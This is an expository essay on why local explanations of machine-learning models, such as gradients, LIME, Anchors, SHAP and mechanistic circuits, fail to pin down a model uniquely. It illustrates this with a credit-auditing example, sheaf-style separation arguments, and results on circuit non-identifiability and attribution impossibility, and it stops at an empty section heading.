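# Why local explanations do not determine a model uniquely

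## What local explanations are, and when they would fix the whole model

A local explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves near one input or within one region of its inputs. For example, a bank that refuses a loan might tell the applicant that the decision depended on their high ratio of debt to income, and that a lower ratio would raise the score for people in a similar position. This explanation does not show how the model treats people with very different finances, for whom debt may count differently or not at all.

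People explain models locally because a usable description of the whole is often out of reach. In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) point out that if a model computes a complicated function, describing it everywhere may amount to writing out the function again. According to *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), the complexity of an explanation that is accurate everywhere grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The complexity of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the model's maximum steepness to the acceptable error.

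Researchers have encouraged people to draw conclusions about a whole model from a collection of local explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed showing users a few representative explanations as a view of the entire model, although they warned that local accuracy does not imply global accuracy. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that for many problems, as few as five local explanations picked from a large set could faithfully imitate the model on the available data. Whether such a collection determines the model's output for every possible input depends on what each explanation contains.

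### Models, regions and rules

A model here is a learned function that turns inputs into outputs. Some models also carry an internal state from one input to the next. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, define a local explanation of a model f at an input x as a pair (R, g). R is a region, meaning any subset of the possible inputs, that contains x, and g is a simple rule that should approximate f inside R. The rule might be a constant, such as "refuse", or a linear formula with one weight per feature. Well-known methods differ a good deal in how clearly they specify R.

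The gradient is among the oldest of these methods. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained a classifier's decision at a point by the gradient of its predicted probability there, a list with one number per feature. A positive number means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability, and a larger number means a stronger effect. They tried this on a classifier that separates one species of iris from two others. One of the two has smaller petals than the target species and the other has larger petals, which a single importance score for petal size would have hidden. A gradient doesn't specify the region where the explanation applies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat it as a linear rule on a small ball around the point, with a radius that varies by method.

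LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds its linear rule by testing the model on altered versions of an input. It first describes the input as a set of simple parts, such as the words in a text. It then removes parts at random, records the model's output for each altered input, and weights each result by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Finally, it fits a linear formula with a limited number of terms to the weighted results. Because the weights shrink gradually with distance, the neighbourhood has no definite edge, and a reader cannot tell from the finished formula where it stops being accurate.

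Two years later, the same three researchers took up that problem in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which replaced the linear formula with an if-then rule whose conditions define the region. A rule qualifies as an anchor if the model gives the same output for a set share of the inputs that satisfy its conditions, 95 per cent in their experiments. For loans from the Lending Club website, one rule was that a FICO score (a standard American credit score) of 649 or less means a bad loan, and another was that a score between 649 and 699, with a loan of between $5,400 and $10,000, means a good one. The paper also showed how an explanation can mislead when its region is unstated. In a LIME explanation of one film review, the word "not" counted in favour of a positive verdict, and a reader who applied this to a second review would have got the model's behaviour wrong.

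Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, also distinguish rules with an explicit scope from linear formulas whose scope is sometimes unspecified. Some popular methods do not fit the pair (R, g). SHAP, for example, is a feature attribution method, which assigns each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave it out of their framework because it is unclear which region, or even which rule, the numbers describe.

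Local fit is how closely g matches f inside R. For a classifier, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure the misfit as the probability that g and f disagree on an input drawn from the real data, given that it falls in R. For numerical outputs, the usual measure is an average of squared differences. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, generates 50,000 artificial points within a fixed radius and takes the root of the mean squared difference between g and f. Because these measures are averages, g can score very well and still be badly wrong in a small part of R.

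A good fit is also easy to achieve if the region is small enough. In the extreme case, R contains only x, and a rule that repeats f(x) fits perfectly but is worthless. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore measure region size separately. Their measure, locality, is the smallest share of the data distribution that falls inside any one explanation's region.

### An auditor with 10,000 explanations

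Suppose an auditor is assessing a lender's credit model. The model takes ten features of an applicant, such as income, debt and years in work, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and returns a score that decides whether the lender approves the loan. The possible inputs form a ten-dimensional cube. The auditor has 10,000 local explanations, each giving a simple rule for the score in one region of the cube. For example, one rule might be that the score is about 0.2 + 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt for applicants whose features all lie within 0.05 of a particular applicant's.

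The auditor has to report what the whole model does. For instance, a regulator might ask whether a higher income ever lowers an applicant's score. Income does not have a negative weight in any of the 10,000 explanations, and the auditor must decide whether that is enough to answer no.

The arrangement is close to the one Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study, and their motivating examples include credit lending. Their auditor sees a sample of inputs, the model's decisions on them and the explanations given for those decisions, but cannot inspect the model directly.

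"The whole model" also needs a definition. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a global explanation relative to a task-relevant region, such as the inputs on which people intend to use the model. The auditor could choose every point of the cube, or only the combinations of features that a real applicant might have. Either choice is reasonable, but the auditor has to make it before asking whether the explanations are enough.

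### When local agreement settles everything

A cover is a collection of regions, possibly overlapping, that together contain every point of the space. A collection that misses even one point is not a cover, whereas the "coverage" that Seppäläinen and colleagues report is a proportion, the share of items in a dataset that at least one local rule predicts well enough. If the regions form a cover and agreement is exact on each one, only one model is possible, which can be proved in two lines.

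If two models f and h give equal outputs at every point of every region in a cover, then f(x) = h(x) for every input x, because some region of the cover contains x.

Since x could be any input, the two models are equal everywhere. They need not be smooth, and the regions need not overlap or be finite in number. One model could be a neural network and the other a lookup table. If the auditor's 10,000 regions filled the cube and each rule gave the model's exact score throughout its region, only one function would fit the file.

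It follows that if two credit models both match everything in the file and still treat some applicant differently, one of the conditions in the proof has failed. There are four loopholes:

- "Agree" may mean something weaker than equal outputs, such as the same decision to approve or refuse with different scores behind it.
- The explanation may drop information about the model, as a gradient does when it gives the slope of the score without its level.
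- The regions may fail to cover the real domain, and the two models can differ freely in the gaps.
- Whoever checked the explanations may have sampled each region at a limited number of points, and the models can differ between those points.

These loopholes can leave many models consistent with the explanations. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation rules out any pattern of predictions that the model's output at the explained point had not already ruled out. If the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable, a gradient rules out no further patterns, and neither does any finite number of gradients, even 10,000. For any finite random sample of further applicants, with probability 1, every set of scores that was possible before the auditor saw the gradients remains possible afterwards.

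This does not conflict with the two-line proof. A gradient gives the model's slope at a single point, and 10,000 points do not cover a cube. But an anchor with a precision of exactly 100 per cent gives the model's decision across a whole box, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero. Günther and colleagues prove that such an anchor rules out alternative models, even when the model may be a decision tree of any depth.

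### Uniqueness and existence

The proof shows that at most one model can match exact explanations on a cover, but not that local explanations can always be assembled into a global one. The first claim concerns separation, the property that two global objects are the same if they agree on every region of a cover. The second concerns gluing, the property that local objects can be joined into one global object if they agree wherever their regions overlap.

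Whether local explanations can be glued together depends on what counts as a global explanation. In a version of the credit case where income is the only feature, one local explanation gives the rule "score = income" for incomes from 0 to 0.5, and another gives "score = 0.5" for incomes from 0.5 to 1. The rules agree at 0.5, the only point the two regions share. If any function can be a global explanation, the two rules join into a score that rises and then stays flat. But if a global explanation must be a single linear formula, none fits both halves, so gluing fails. Separation still holds, because two linear formulas that match on both halves are the same formula.

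Separation matters most to the auditor. The lender's model already exists, so the open question is whether a different model would have produced the same file. Gluing is still useful as a check, because if two rules give different scores for an applicant in the overlap of their regions, at least one of them is wrong about the model there.

Both properties come from sheaf theory, the branch of mathematics that studies data attached to regions of a space. A presheaf assigns a set of possible explanations to each region and specifies how to cut an explanation down to any smaller region inside. The cut-down explanation is called a restriction of the original. A presheaf is a sheaf if separation and gluing both hold.

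Temperature maps are an everyday example of a sheaf. Each part of a country has a set of all the temperature maps one could draw of it, and restricting a map means cutting out the piece that covers a smaller area. Two national maps that match in every county are the same map, and county maps that match wherever they overlap can be joined into a national one. Kvinge, Joslyn and colleagues (2021) note in *Sheaves as a Framework for Understanding and Interpreting Model Fit* that functions in general also form a sheaf when there is no restriction on which functions count. Now suppose the national office files each national map with a note of its annual budget, which no county map includes. Two national files could then differ even if all their county maps were identical. This is a failure of separation, and it has the same form as the auditor's problem.

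In *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems* (March 2026), Wang applies the two questions to interpretability, the field that tries to explain why models produce the outputs they do. Wang observes that current methods give explanations for particular data points, circuits or feature directions, "never for the model as a whole", and asks whether these explanations fit together. The models in Wang's framework are machines with internal states, and a map called the judge translates their raw inputs and outputs into a human interpreter's concepts. Wang proves separation for one notion of sameness, by the same point-by-point argument as above, and gives a counterexample to gluing. Wang says that the questions come from sheaf theory and that the proofs use more elementary mathematics.

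Kvinge and colleagues had already used sheaves in machine learning in 2021, to compare how well a model fits subgroups of a dataset with how well it fits the whole. Several other papers from 2026 take a local-to-global view of explanation. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) proposes describing a network's internal features with an atlas of local charts and measuring where the charts fail to fit together. *SEAM* (2026), on scientific machine learning, accepts a family of local explanations only if neighbouring explanations agree wherever they overlap. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) applies sheaves to the internal representations of transformers, the networks behind current language models. It is less clear how often local explanations of real models fail to fit together. In the April talk *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability*, Wang (2026) listed this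 as an open question that needs experiments on transformers.

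## Deciding what counts as agreement between two models

Two credit models can agree in several senses. They might approve the same applicants but give them different scores, or give the same scores through different internal calculations. An auditor who compares explanations region by region has to choose one of these senses first. Only some of them satisfy separation, which means that models that agree in every region agree overall.

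From strictest to loosest, the main choices are:

- The two have the same internal structure, meaning the same states and the same steps between them (structural agreement).
- They give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, however they work inside (behavioural agreement).
- They give the same outputs for the inputs that occur in the region, and may differ for other inputs (restricted-interface agreement).
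- They give the same top answer, such as "approve" or the most likely next word, with different scores or probabilities behind it.

The names in brackets come from the April talk by Wang, who notes that structural agreement implies behavioural agreement, which implies restricted-interface agreement. Comparing only top answers loosens the standard in a different way, by ignoring detail in the outputs rather than leaving out inputs.

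### Machines with states, and the judge

The difference between structure and output matters most for models that carry an internal state from one input to the next. Suppose the lender also has a system that keeps a record of each customer's standing. Each month, the system reads the customer's bank statement, updates the standing and decides whether to keep or cut their credit limit. The same statement can lead to different decisions, depending on what happened in earlier months.

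Wang represents such systems as Mealy machines. A Mealy machine has a set of states S, a set of inputs I, a set of outputs O and a rule α: S × I → S × O that takes the current state and an input and returns the next state and an output. A model that scores each applicant separately is the special case with one state. A region of a machine contains some of its states and some of its inputs.

The judge consists of two maps that translate raw inputs and outputs into an interpreter's concepts. The map j_I groups inputs that look the same to the interpreter, and j_O does the same for outputs. For the monthly review, j_I might turn a bank statement into "paid" or "missed", and j_O might turn a new limit of £2,315 into "keep" or "cut".

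An explanation is then another machine, usually a simpler one, that works with the judge's concepts, together with a map ψ from the original machine's states to its own. Running the original machine for a step and translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then running the explanation. Suppose the lender's system, starting from the same state, cuts the limit after one statement the judge labels "missed" and keeps it after another. No explanation that uses this judge can be exact, and the auditor would need a judge that distinguishes the two statements. Wang calls the judge the central design choice, because whether local explanations determine a global one can depend on it.

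Wang's definitions compare two explanations of the same machine. For the auditor, each explanation is a candidate account of what the lender's system does.

### Same internal structure

The strictest standard would require the two explanations to be identical. Wang considers this too strict because it separates explanations that differ only in inessential internal structure, such as a spare state that the original machine never uses. Wang's next standard, cogerm equivalence, ignores these differences. Two explanations are cogerm-equivalent over a region if they share a common core, a machine that fits inside both and accounts for every state in the region.

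Let (M1, ψ1) and (M2, ψ2) be explanations over a region U. Wang's Definition 3.4 requires a core machine C, a map φ from U to C, and maps i1 from C to M1 and i2 from C to M2. All three maps must respect the machines' steps, and i1 and i2 must also be one-to-one and leave inputs and outputs unchanged. Finally, mapping through C must recover the original explanations, so that i1(φ(s)) = ψ1(s) and i2(φ(s)) = ψ2(s) for every state s in U.

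Wang illustrates how strict this is with two machines that always give the same output but have no common core. One moves around a loop of three states and the other around a loop of six. A core that contains one state must also contain the state that follows it, so a core of the first machine must include all three states and a core of the second must include all six. A common core would need exactly three states and exactly six, which is impossible. The difference is visible even in a region with a single state, because the core must still include the whole loop.

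Other structural differences do not show up in any single region. Suppose the original machine has two states, x and y, that behave alike. Whatever the input, each gives the output 0 and the machine stays in the same state. Consider two explanations:

- M1 has one state, p, and sends both x and y to it.
- M2 has two identical states, q1 and q2, and sends x to q1 and y to q2.

The explanatory states p, q1 and q2 each output 0 and transition to themselves. To compare M1 and M2 on the region {x}, let the core C be a machine with a single state c that does the same. Set φ(x) = c, i1(c) = p and i2(c) = q1. Both i1 and i2 are one-to-one, and composing them with φ sends x to p in M1 and to q1 in M2, as Definition 3.4 requires. The same core works for {y}, with φ(y) = c and i2(c) = q2. M1 and M2 therefore agree on {x} and on {y}, which together cover the machine.

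M1 and M2 do not agree on {x, y}. M1 has only one state and i1 is one-to-one, so any common core has only one state. The map φ must send both x and y to that state, which i2 then sends to a single state of M2. But M2 sends x to q1 and y to q2, so no common core exists, and separation fails for structural agreement.

In this example, M1 describes one mechanism that handles both cases and M2 describes two duplicates. Someone who examines x and y in separate regions cannot tell which description is right, but someone who examines a region containing both states can. The difference can matter to a developer who repairs the mechanism behind x, because the repair also changes y only if the mechanism is shared. Wang traces the failure of separation to "extra states" in the local cores, which the explained region never uses and which can conflict from one region to the next. The cores in this example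 have no extra states, so separation can fail without them.

### Same outputs for every sequence of inputs

Behavioural equivalence ignores internal structure. Two explanations are behaviourally equivalent if, for every state s in the region, M1 started from ψ1(s) and M2 started from ψ2(s) give the same outputs for every sequence of interpretable inputs, of any length. The loops of three and six states meet this standard, as do the shared mechanism and its duplicated rival. Wang considers the standard natural for interpretability because people use explanations to predict behaviour, and two explanations that always make the same predictions are interchangeable for that purpose.

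Wang proves that separation holds under this standard by applying the two-line argument for ordinary functions to states instead of inputs. Any state s lies in some region of the cover. Since the two explanations are equivalent on that region, they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs when started from s.

A looser standard can succeed where a stricter one fails because the auditor has less to check in each region, but the auditor can also conclude less about the whole. The behavioural theorem does not settle whether x and y share a mechanism, because behavioural equivalence does not depend on whether they do.

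The theorem depends on the comparison in each region covering every sequence of inputs, including inputs that never occur there. Suppose one region of the monthly review contains only customers who have always paid, so that every record in it reads "paid, keep". According to one explanation, the system cuts the limit after a missed payment. According to another, it never cuts the limit. Both fit all the records, but they are not behaviourally equivalent on this region because they give different outputs for a "missed" input.

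An auditor who compares the two explanations only on the region's own records has therefore not done the check that the theorem requires. The full comparison would show that the explanations differ, but not which one is right about the lender's system. To learn that, the auditor would have to see how the system responds to a missed payment.

### Same outputs for the region's own inputs

Restricted-interface equivalence is closer to what an auditor can usually check. Two explanations are compared only on sequences built from interpretable inputs that occur in the region. The two explanations of the customers who always paid are equivalent by this standard, because the only sequences to test are "paid", "paid, paid" and so on.

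Separation now needs an extra assumption. Wang proves separation when every region of the cover includes every kind of input that occurs in the whole, as seen through the judge. Regions that divide the machine's states but each keep all its inputs always meet this requirement. If the regions split the inputs between them, separation can fail, and Wang gives a two-state counterexample. This failure comes from memory, because if neither the model nor the explanations carry a state, each input can be tested by itself and the two-line proof for ordinary functions applies.

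The extra assumption matters because much interpretability research produces explanations of this restricted kind. Wang associates behavioural equivalence with claims that a feature detects something "across all inputs", and restricted-interface equivalence with claims that a circuit does something on a particular distribution. A researcher who has tested a circuit on one dataset has evidence only for the restricted claim.

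Wang's result for behavioural equivalence also applies when comparing the models' top answers, because the auditor can choose a judge whose output map keeps only the top answer.

| Standard | Two explanations agree in a region if | Does agreement in every region imply agreement overall? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural (cogerm) | a common core fits inside both | Not always |
| Behavioural | they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, including inputs from outside the region | Yes |
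| Restricted-interface | they give the same outputs for sequences of the region's own inputs | Yes, if every region includes every kind of input |
| Top answer | they give the same top answer for every sequence of inputs | Yes, but only about top answers |

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have also found that different internal explanations can account for the same behaviour in a trained network. They try to explain a network by the internal steps that produce its outputs. They often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself, and then interpret it as an algorithm.

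In 2025, Méloux and colleagues asked whether this process leads to a single explanation. They trained networks on simple tasks such as logic functions, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also examined the reverse approach, which is to propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that the 2025 study found neither approach to be identifiable, meaning that neither picks out a unique explanation.

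Tests that change a network's internal values can sometimes narrow the choice. *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two circuits that input-output tests had failed to separate, both from a very small network. When the researchers changed values inside the circuits within their normal range, one circuit tracked the full network slightly better. More extreme changes inside the circuits did not help, because most candidate circuits passed. Extreme changes to parts of the network outside the circuits broke every candidate. The researchers preferred one circuit overall but did not think the gap was big enough to be sure.

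Sun and Toneva respond to the problem by counting two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two networks' interpretations are equivalent, they make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour. They then measure how well a linear formula can convert one network's internal values into another's. The two networks score near 1 if one resembles the other as closely as it resembles its own variants.

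They tested the method on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs that used the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against one another, and only 0.01 against the counting algorithms. Networks with nearly the same behaviour can therefore work in very different ways. The method can detect this, but it requires access to the networks' internals, so an auditor who sees only inputs, outputs and local explanations cannot use it.

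Circuits can also look different and do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models, using a task in which the model repeats an earlier word, and varied how common the words were. The circuits differed in structure, but the connections specific to one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small networks to follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. They conclude that a difference in structure does not by itself show a difference in mechanism.

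*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for GPT-2 small, an early language model. Mahale searched for the circuits that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", using thousands of combinations of published settings, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. Mahale also turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, and 73 per cent of pairs gave different statements. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the network's early layers, and the next most common in the late layers.

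Mahale's circuits also differed in their outputs. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 per cent of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Two models can be equally accurate and still give different answers. For instance, if two credit models each make the right decision for 80 of 100 applicants but make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 40 applicants.

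The two studies are hard to compare. Makou and colleagues used one discovery method and varied the inputs, whereas Mahale varied the method and included many poor circuits. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51 per cent for the smallest circuits to 95 per cent for the largest. But poor circuits cannot fully explain the low agreement, since kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size. Mahale studied one model and one task, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

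### Same answer, different probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a separate step picks one. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49, while a second gives them 0.99 and 0.01. If the separate step always takes the most probable token, both models answer "yes" and look identical. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the first model answers "no" about half the time and the second about once in a hundred.

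Yavuz's experiments suggest that explanations based on top answers may be least unique when the model is unsure. Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz then replaced the values of 12 chosen neurons with their values from a simpler question whose answer is Simba. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the correct one.

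Next, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. Someone who had found only one of these subsets might have taken it for the part of the network responsible for the answer.

Such alternatives existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model had a small preference for the correct answer, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it had a large one. Yavuz calls this result exploratory, having chosen the cutoff between small and large after seeing some of the results. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets by comparing the scores of two possible answers, without checking what text the model would write in each case.

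For the credit auditor, the right standard depends on the regulator's question. The regulator asked about scores, so the auditor has to compare scores rather than decisions. Suppose the lender approves every applicant who scores above 0.5. If a rise in income lowers someone's score from 0.9 to 0.6, the lender still approves the loan, and a record of decisions shows no change. Two models could therefore make the same decision for every possible applicant, even though a higher income never lowers the score in one and often does in the other.

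However, requiring exactly equal outputs can be too strict for large language models. According to *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, the same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, because the order in which a computer adds numbers affects rounding. These differences can change an early token and then everything that follows. For a reasoning model that always takes the most probable token, changing the hardware can shift accuracy by up to 9 per cent. An auditor of such a model needs to allow some tolerance in the probabilities. Comparing only top answers would not avoid the problem, because a rounding difference can change the top answer when two tokens are almost equally likely.

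## Checking what each explanation leaves out

An auditor who wants to compare scores may find that the explanations in the file do not include them. A gradient gives only the slope of the score. A feature attribution divides the score among the features, but it may not show whether the score would rise or fall if a feature changed. Either can be accurate and still fit several models that behave differently.

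### Gradients lose the level of the score

If two models have the same gradient at every point of a connected region, meaning one in which a path joins any two points, they can differ only by a constant there. This is because their difference has a gradient of zero, so it cannot change along any path. One model could score every applicant in the region 0.2 higher than the other, for example, but the gap could not vary between applicants. An auditor who knows the gradient throughout the region and the score of one applicant in it can therefore rule out all but one model there.

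If the domain consists of separate pieces, each piece has its own unknown constant. For example, suppose the possible inputs run from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. The function that is 0 on both intervals has a gradient of zero everywhere, and so does the function that is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. One known output on the second interval distinguishes these two, but the auditor needs a known output on each interval to determine an unknown function completely.

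Yes/no features split a credit model's inputs into separate pieces. Suppose one feature is 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else. No applicant has a value in between, so no continuous path joins the two groups. If two models differ only in that one adds 0.3 to every homeowner's score, their gradients in all the other features are identical, and a file of those gradients would not reveal the difference. Five yes/no features create up to 32 pieces, each with its own constant that the gradients don't determine.

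Gradient explanations leave out even more when the model is a decision tree. A tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives every input in a box the same output, so its gradient is zero at almost every input, as Günther and colleagues point out. The auditor would receive a row of zeros for nearly every applicant, whatever scores the tree gives them.

### The same problem in generative models

Lost constants are also a problem for generative models, which learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data. Many of these models learn the gradient of the logarithm of the data's probability density. Suppose the data form two well-separated clusters, one with 80 per cent of the examples and the other with 20 per cent. Within a cluster, the log density is the log of the cluster's share plus a term for the cluster's shape. The share is constant, so it disappears from the gradient. A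 model that gives each cluster a 50 per cent share therefore has almost the same gradients as the correct model wherever there are data.

*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) notes that a method that matches gradients is "completely blind" to the relative size of two disconnected clusters. According to *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026), Wenliang and Kanagawa demonstrated this in 2020 for bell-shaped clusters, whose gradients became harder to tell apart as the clusters moved further apart. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that matching higher derivatives as well does not help, because a constant disappears from those too.

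If a region of positive density connects the clusters, the gradients along that region determine the clusters' relative sizes. But if the density in the region is almost zero, few or no training examples fall there, so the training data provide little evidence about those gradients.

Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, often get the proportions right anyway. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A diffusion model trains on copies of the data with different amounts of random noise. The noise spreads the clusters until they overlap, but doesn't change their proportions. Where the clusters overlap, an 80:20 split and a 50:50 split have clearly different gradients, and many of the noisy training examples fall there.

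Dennehy and colleagues measure this effect with a sensitivity index. The squared error in a cluster's estimated share is at most the average squared error in the gradients, weighted across noise levels, divided by the index. If that average is 0.001 and the index is 0.1, the estimated share is off by at most 0.1. If the index is close to zero, the shares can be badly wrong even when the gradients are nearly perfect. The index depends on the noise levels the developer chooses, and they found that a poor choice can lead the model to produce too many examples from one cluster.

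### Small errors in the slope add up

An auditor will usually know the gradients only approximately. If two models give the same output at the start of a path, and their gradients differ by at most e at every point along it, their outputs at the end can differ by as much as e times the path's length.

A model that scores black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels has 900 features. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, the longest straight line through the space of images has length √900, or 30. An error of 0.01 in the gradient looks negligible at any one image, but along this line it allows a gap of 0.3 between the scores at the two ends. For the credit model with ten features, the longest line is only about 3.2, so the same error allows a gap of about 0.03.

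Knowing more outputs reduces the uncertainty, because it depends on the length of the path from the nearest known output. The path must stay where the gradients are known. If realistic applicants occupy a winding part of the cube, the shortest such path between two of them may be much longer than a straight line.

Two models can have almost equal outputs and very different gradients. Günther and colleagues prove that, among functions that are linear except for tiny wiggles, knowing the gradient does not rule out any pattern of predictions, however small the wiggles are. For instance, suppose a lender calculates a score from income x using the formula 0.5x − 0.001 sin(1000x). The score never differs from 0.5x by more than 0.001, so it rises with income on any scale a person would notice. But at x = 0 its slope is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A gradient explanation for an applicant at this point would correctly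 show that a higher income lowers the score, although this is true only for increases of less than about 0.002.

A higher income can lower this model's score, so the literal answer to the regulator's question is yes, but the drop is less than 0.001. The auditor should therefore find out how large a drop the regulator cares about, and over what range of incomes.

### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients calculate

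Two of the best-known feature attribution methods are SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

SHAP measures how the model's average output changes as it takes more of the applicant's features into account. Let J be a set of features. Hold those features at the applicant's values, draw the others at random from background data, and write v(J) for the average output. If J does not include feature j, adding j changes the average by v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J). This change usually depends on which features are already in J, so SHAP takes a weighted average over all the possible sets:

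Φ_j = Σ_J [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of features and |J| is the number in J. The weight is the probability that exactly the features in J come before j in a random ordering of all the features.

Integrated Gradients compares the input x with a reference input x′, called the baseline. For each feature j, it averages the model's slope in that feature along the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies the average by x_j − x′_j.

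Both methods are complete, meaning the attributions add up to the model's output at x minus a reference output. For SHAP the reference is the average output over the background data, and for Integrated Gradients it is the output at the baseline. Both methods are also linear, so for any number λ, the attributions of the model f + λg are those of f plus λ times those of g.

Completeness appeals to people who want an explanation to account for the whole output. It also means that attributions at every possible input would almost determine the model. The attributions for each input would add up to the model's output minus the reference output, so only the reference output, a single constant, would remain unknown, even if the domain were in separate pieces. But the auditor has attributions for only 10,000 applicants, and each provides surprisingly little information about the model's outputs for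 similar applicants.

### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Consider two models with a single feature x, which is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1:

f(x) = x − 8 max(0, |x| − 0.5)

g(x) = −x − 8 max(0, |x| − 0.5)

The second term is zero when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and lowers the output steeply outside that range. The two models are mirror images.

| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
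|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | −5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −3 |
| g(x) | −3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −5 |

At x = 0, both models output 0. Their average output is −1, because the terms x and −x each average to 0 and the term the models share averages to −1. With only one feature, SHAP has to assign it the whole difference between the output and the average, which is 0 − (−1) = 1. SHAP therefore gives x an attribution of 1 in both models, although a small increase in x from 0 raises the output of f and lowers the output of g.

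The positive attribution here means that the output at x = 0 is higher than average. This is true of both models because their outputs are very low near the ends of the range. A reader would probably misread the attribution as meaning that more of the feature raises the output.

Integrated Gradients with a single baseline of −1 can distinguish this pair, giving f an attribution of 5 and g an attribution of 3. But it would not distinguish them if we changed g near −1 to match f at the baseline, even though the behaviour around 0 would stay the same. The choice of baseline also matters, since moving it from −1 to 0 changes the attribution of f from 5 to 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, argues that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers.

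### Why no test on the attributions can be relied on

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem affects every complete and linear method. Suppose we use a model's attributions to decide whether its output rises or falls near x. A test is any rule, possibly random, that turns the attributions into a verdict. The test's sensitivity is its lowest probability of returning "rises" across all models whose output rises near x. Its specificity is its lowest probability of returning "falls" across all models whose output falls near x.

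A person who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which sum to 1. According to the theorems, no test based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee a higher total. The same limit applies to other questions about local behaviour, such as whether the model ignores a feature.

This is because any test receives the same attribution for models f and g, so it must return "rises" with the same probability p for both. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

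One can build such a pair around any input x by choosing how each model behaves near x, then raising or lowering its outputs further away until the average gives the desired attribution. Completeness guarantees that this works for one feature. For several features, each model can be a sum of single-feature functions, and linearity means that each function can be adjusted separately in the same way.

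This construction works only if the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near x does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily satisfy this condition. The background data must also include some inputs outside the neighbourhood, or there would be nowhere to make the adjustment.

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) study linear methods whose attributions change only slightly when the model changes slightly at every input. SHAP meets both conditions. They show that each number such a method produces is an integral of the model's outputs over the input space, in effect a weighted sum in which some weights may be negative. An auditor with SHAP values for 10,000 applicants with ten features each therefore has 100,000 weighted sums. Infinitely many continuous functions share any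 finite list of such sums.

For decision trees of unlimited depth, Günther and colleagues show the stronger result that knowing the SHAP values at x does not rule out any pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs. These values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each sampled input, assign that box any output, and adjust its outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same. The result holds even when the tree's score is a sum of one-feature functions, for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. It also holds for any finite number of explanations.

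### How often attributions mislead

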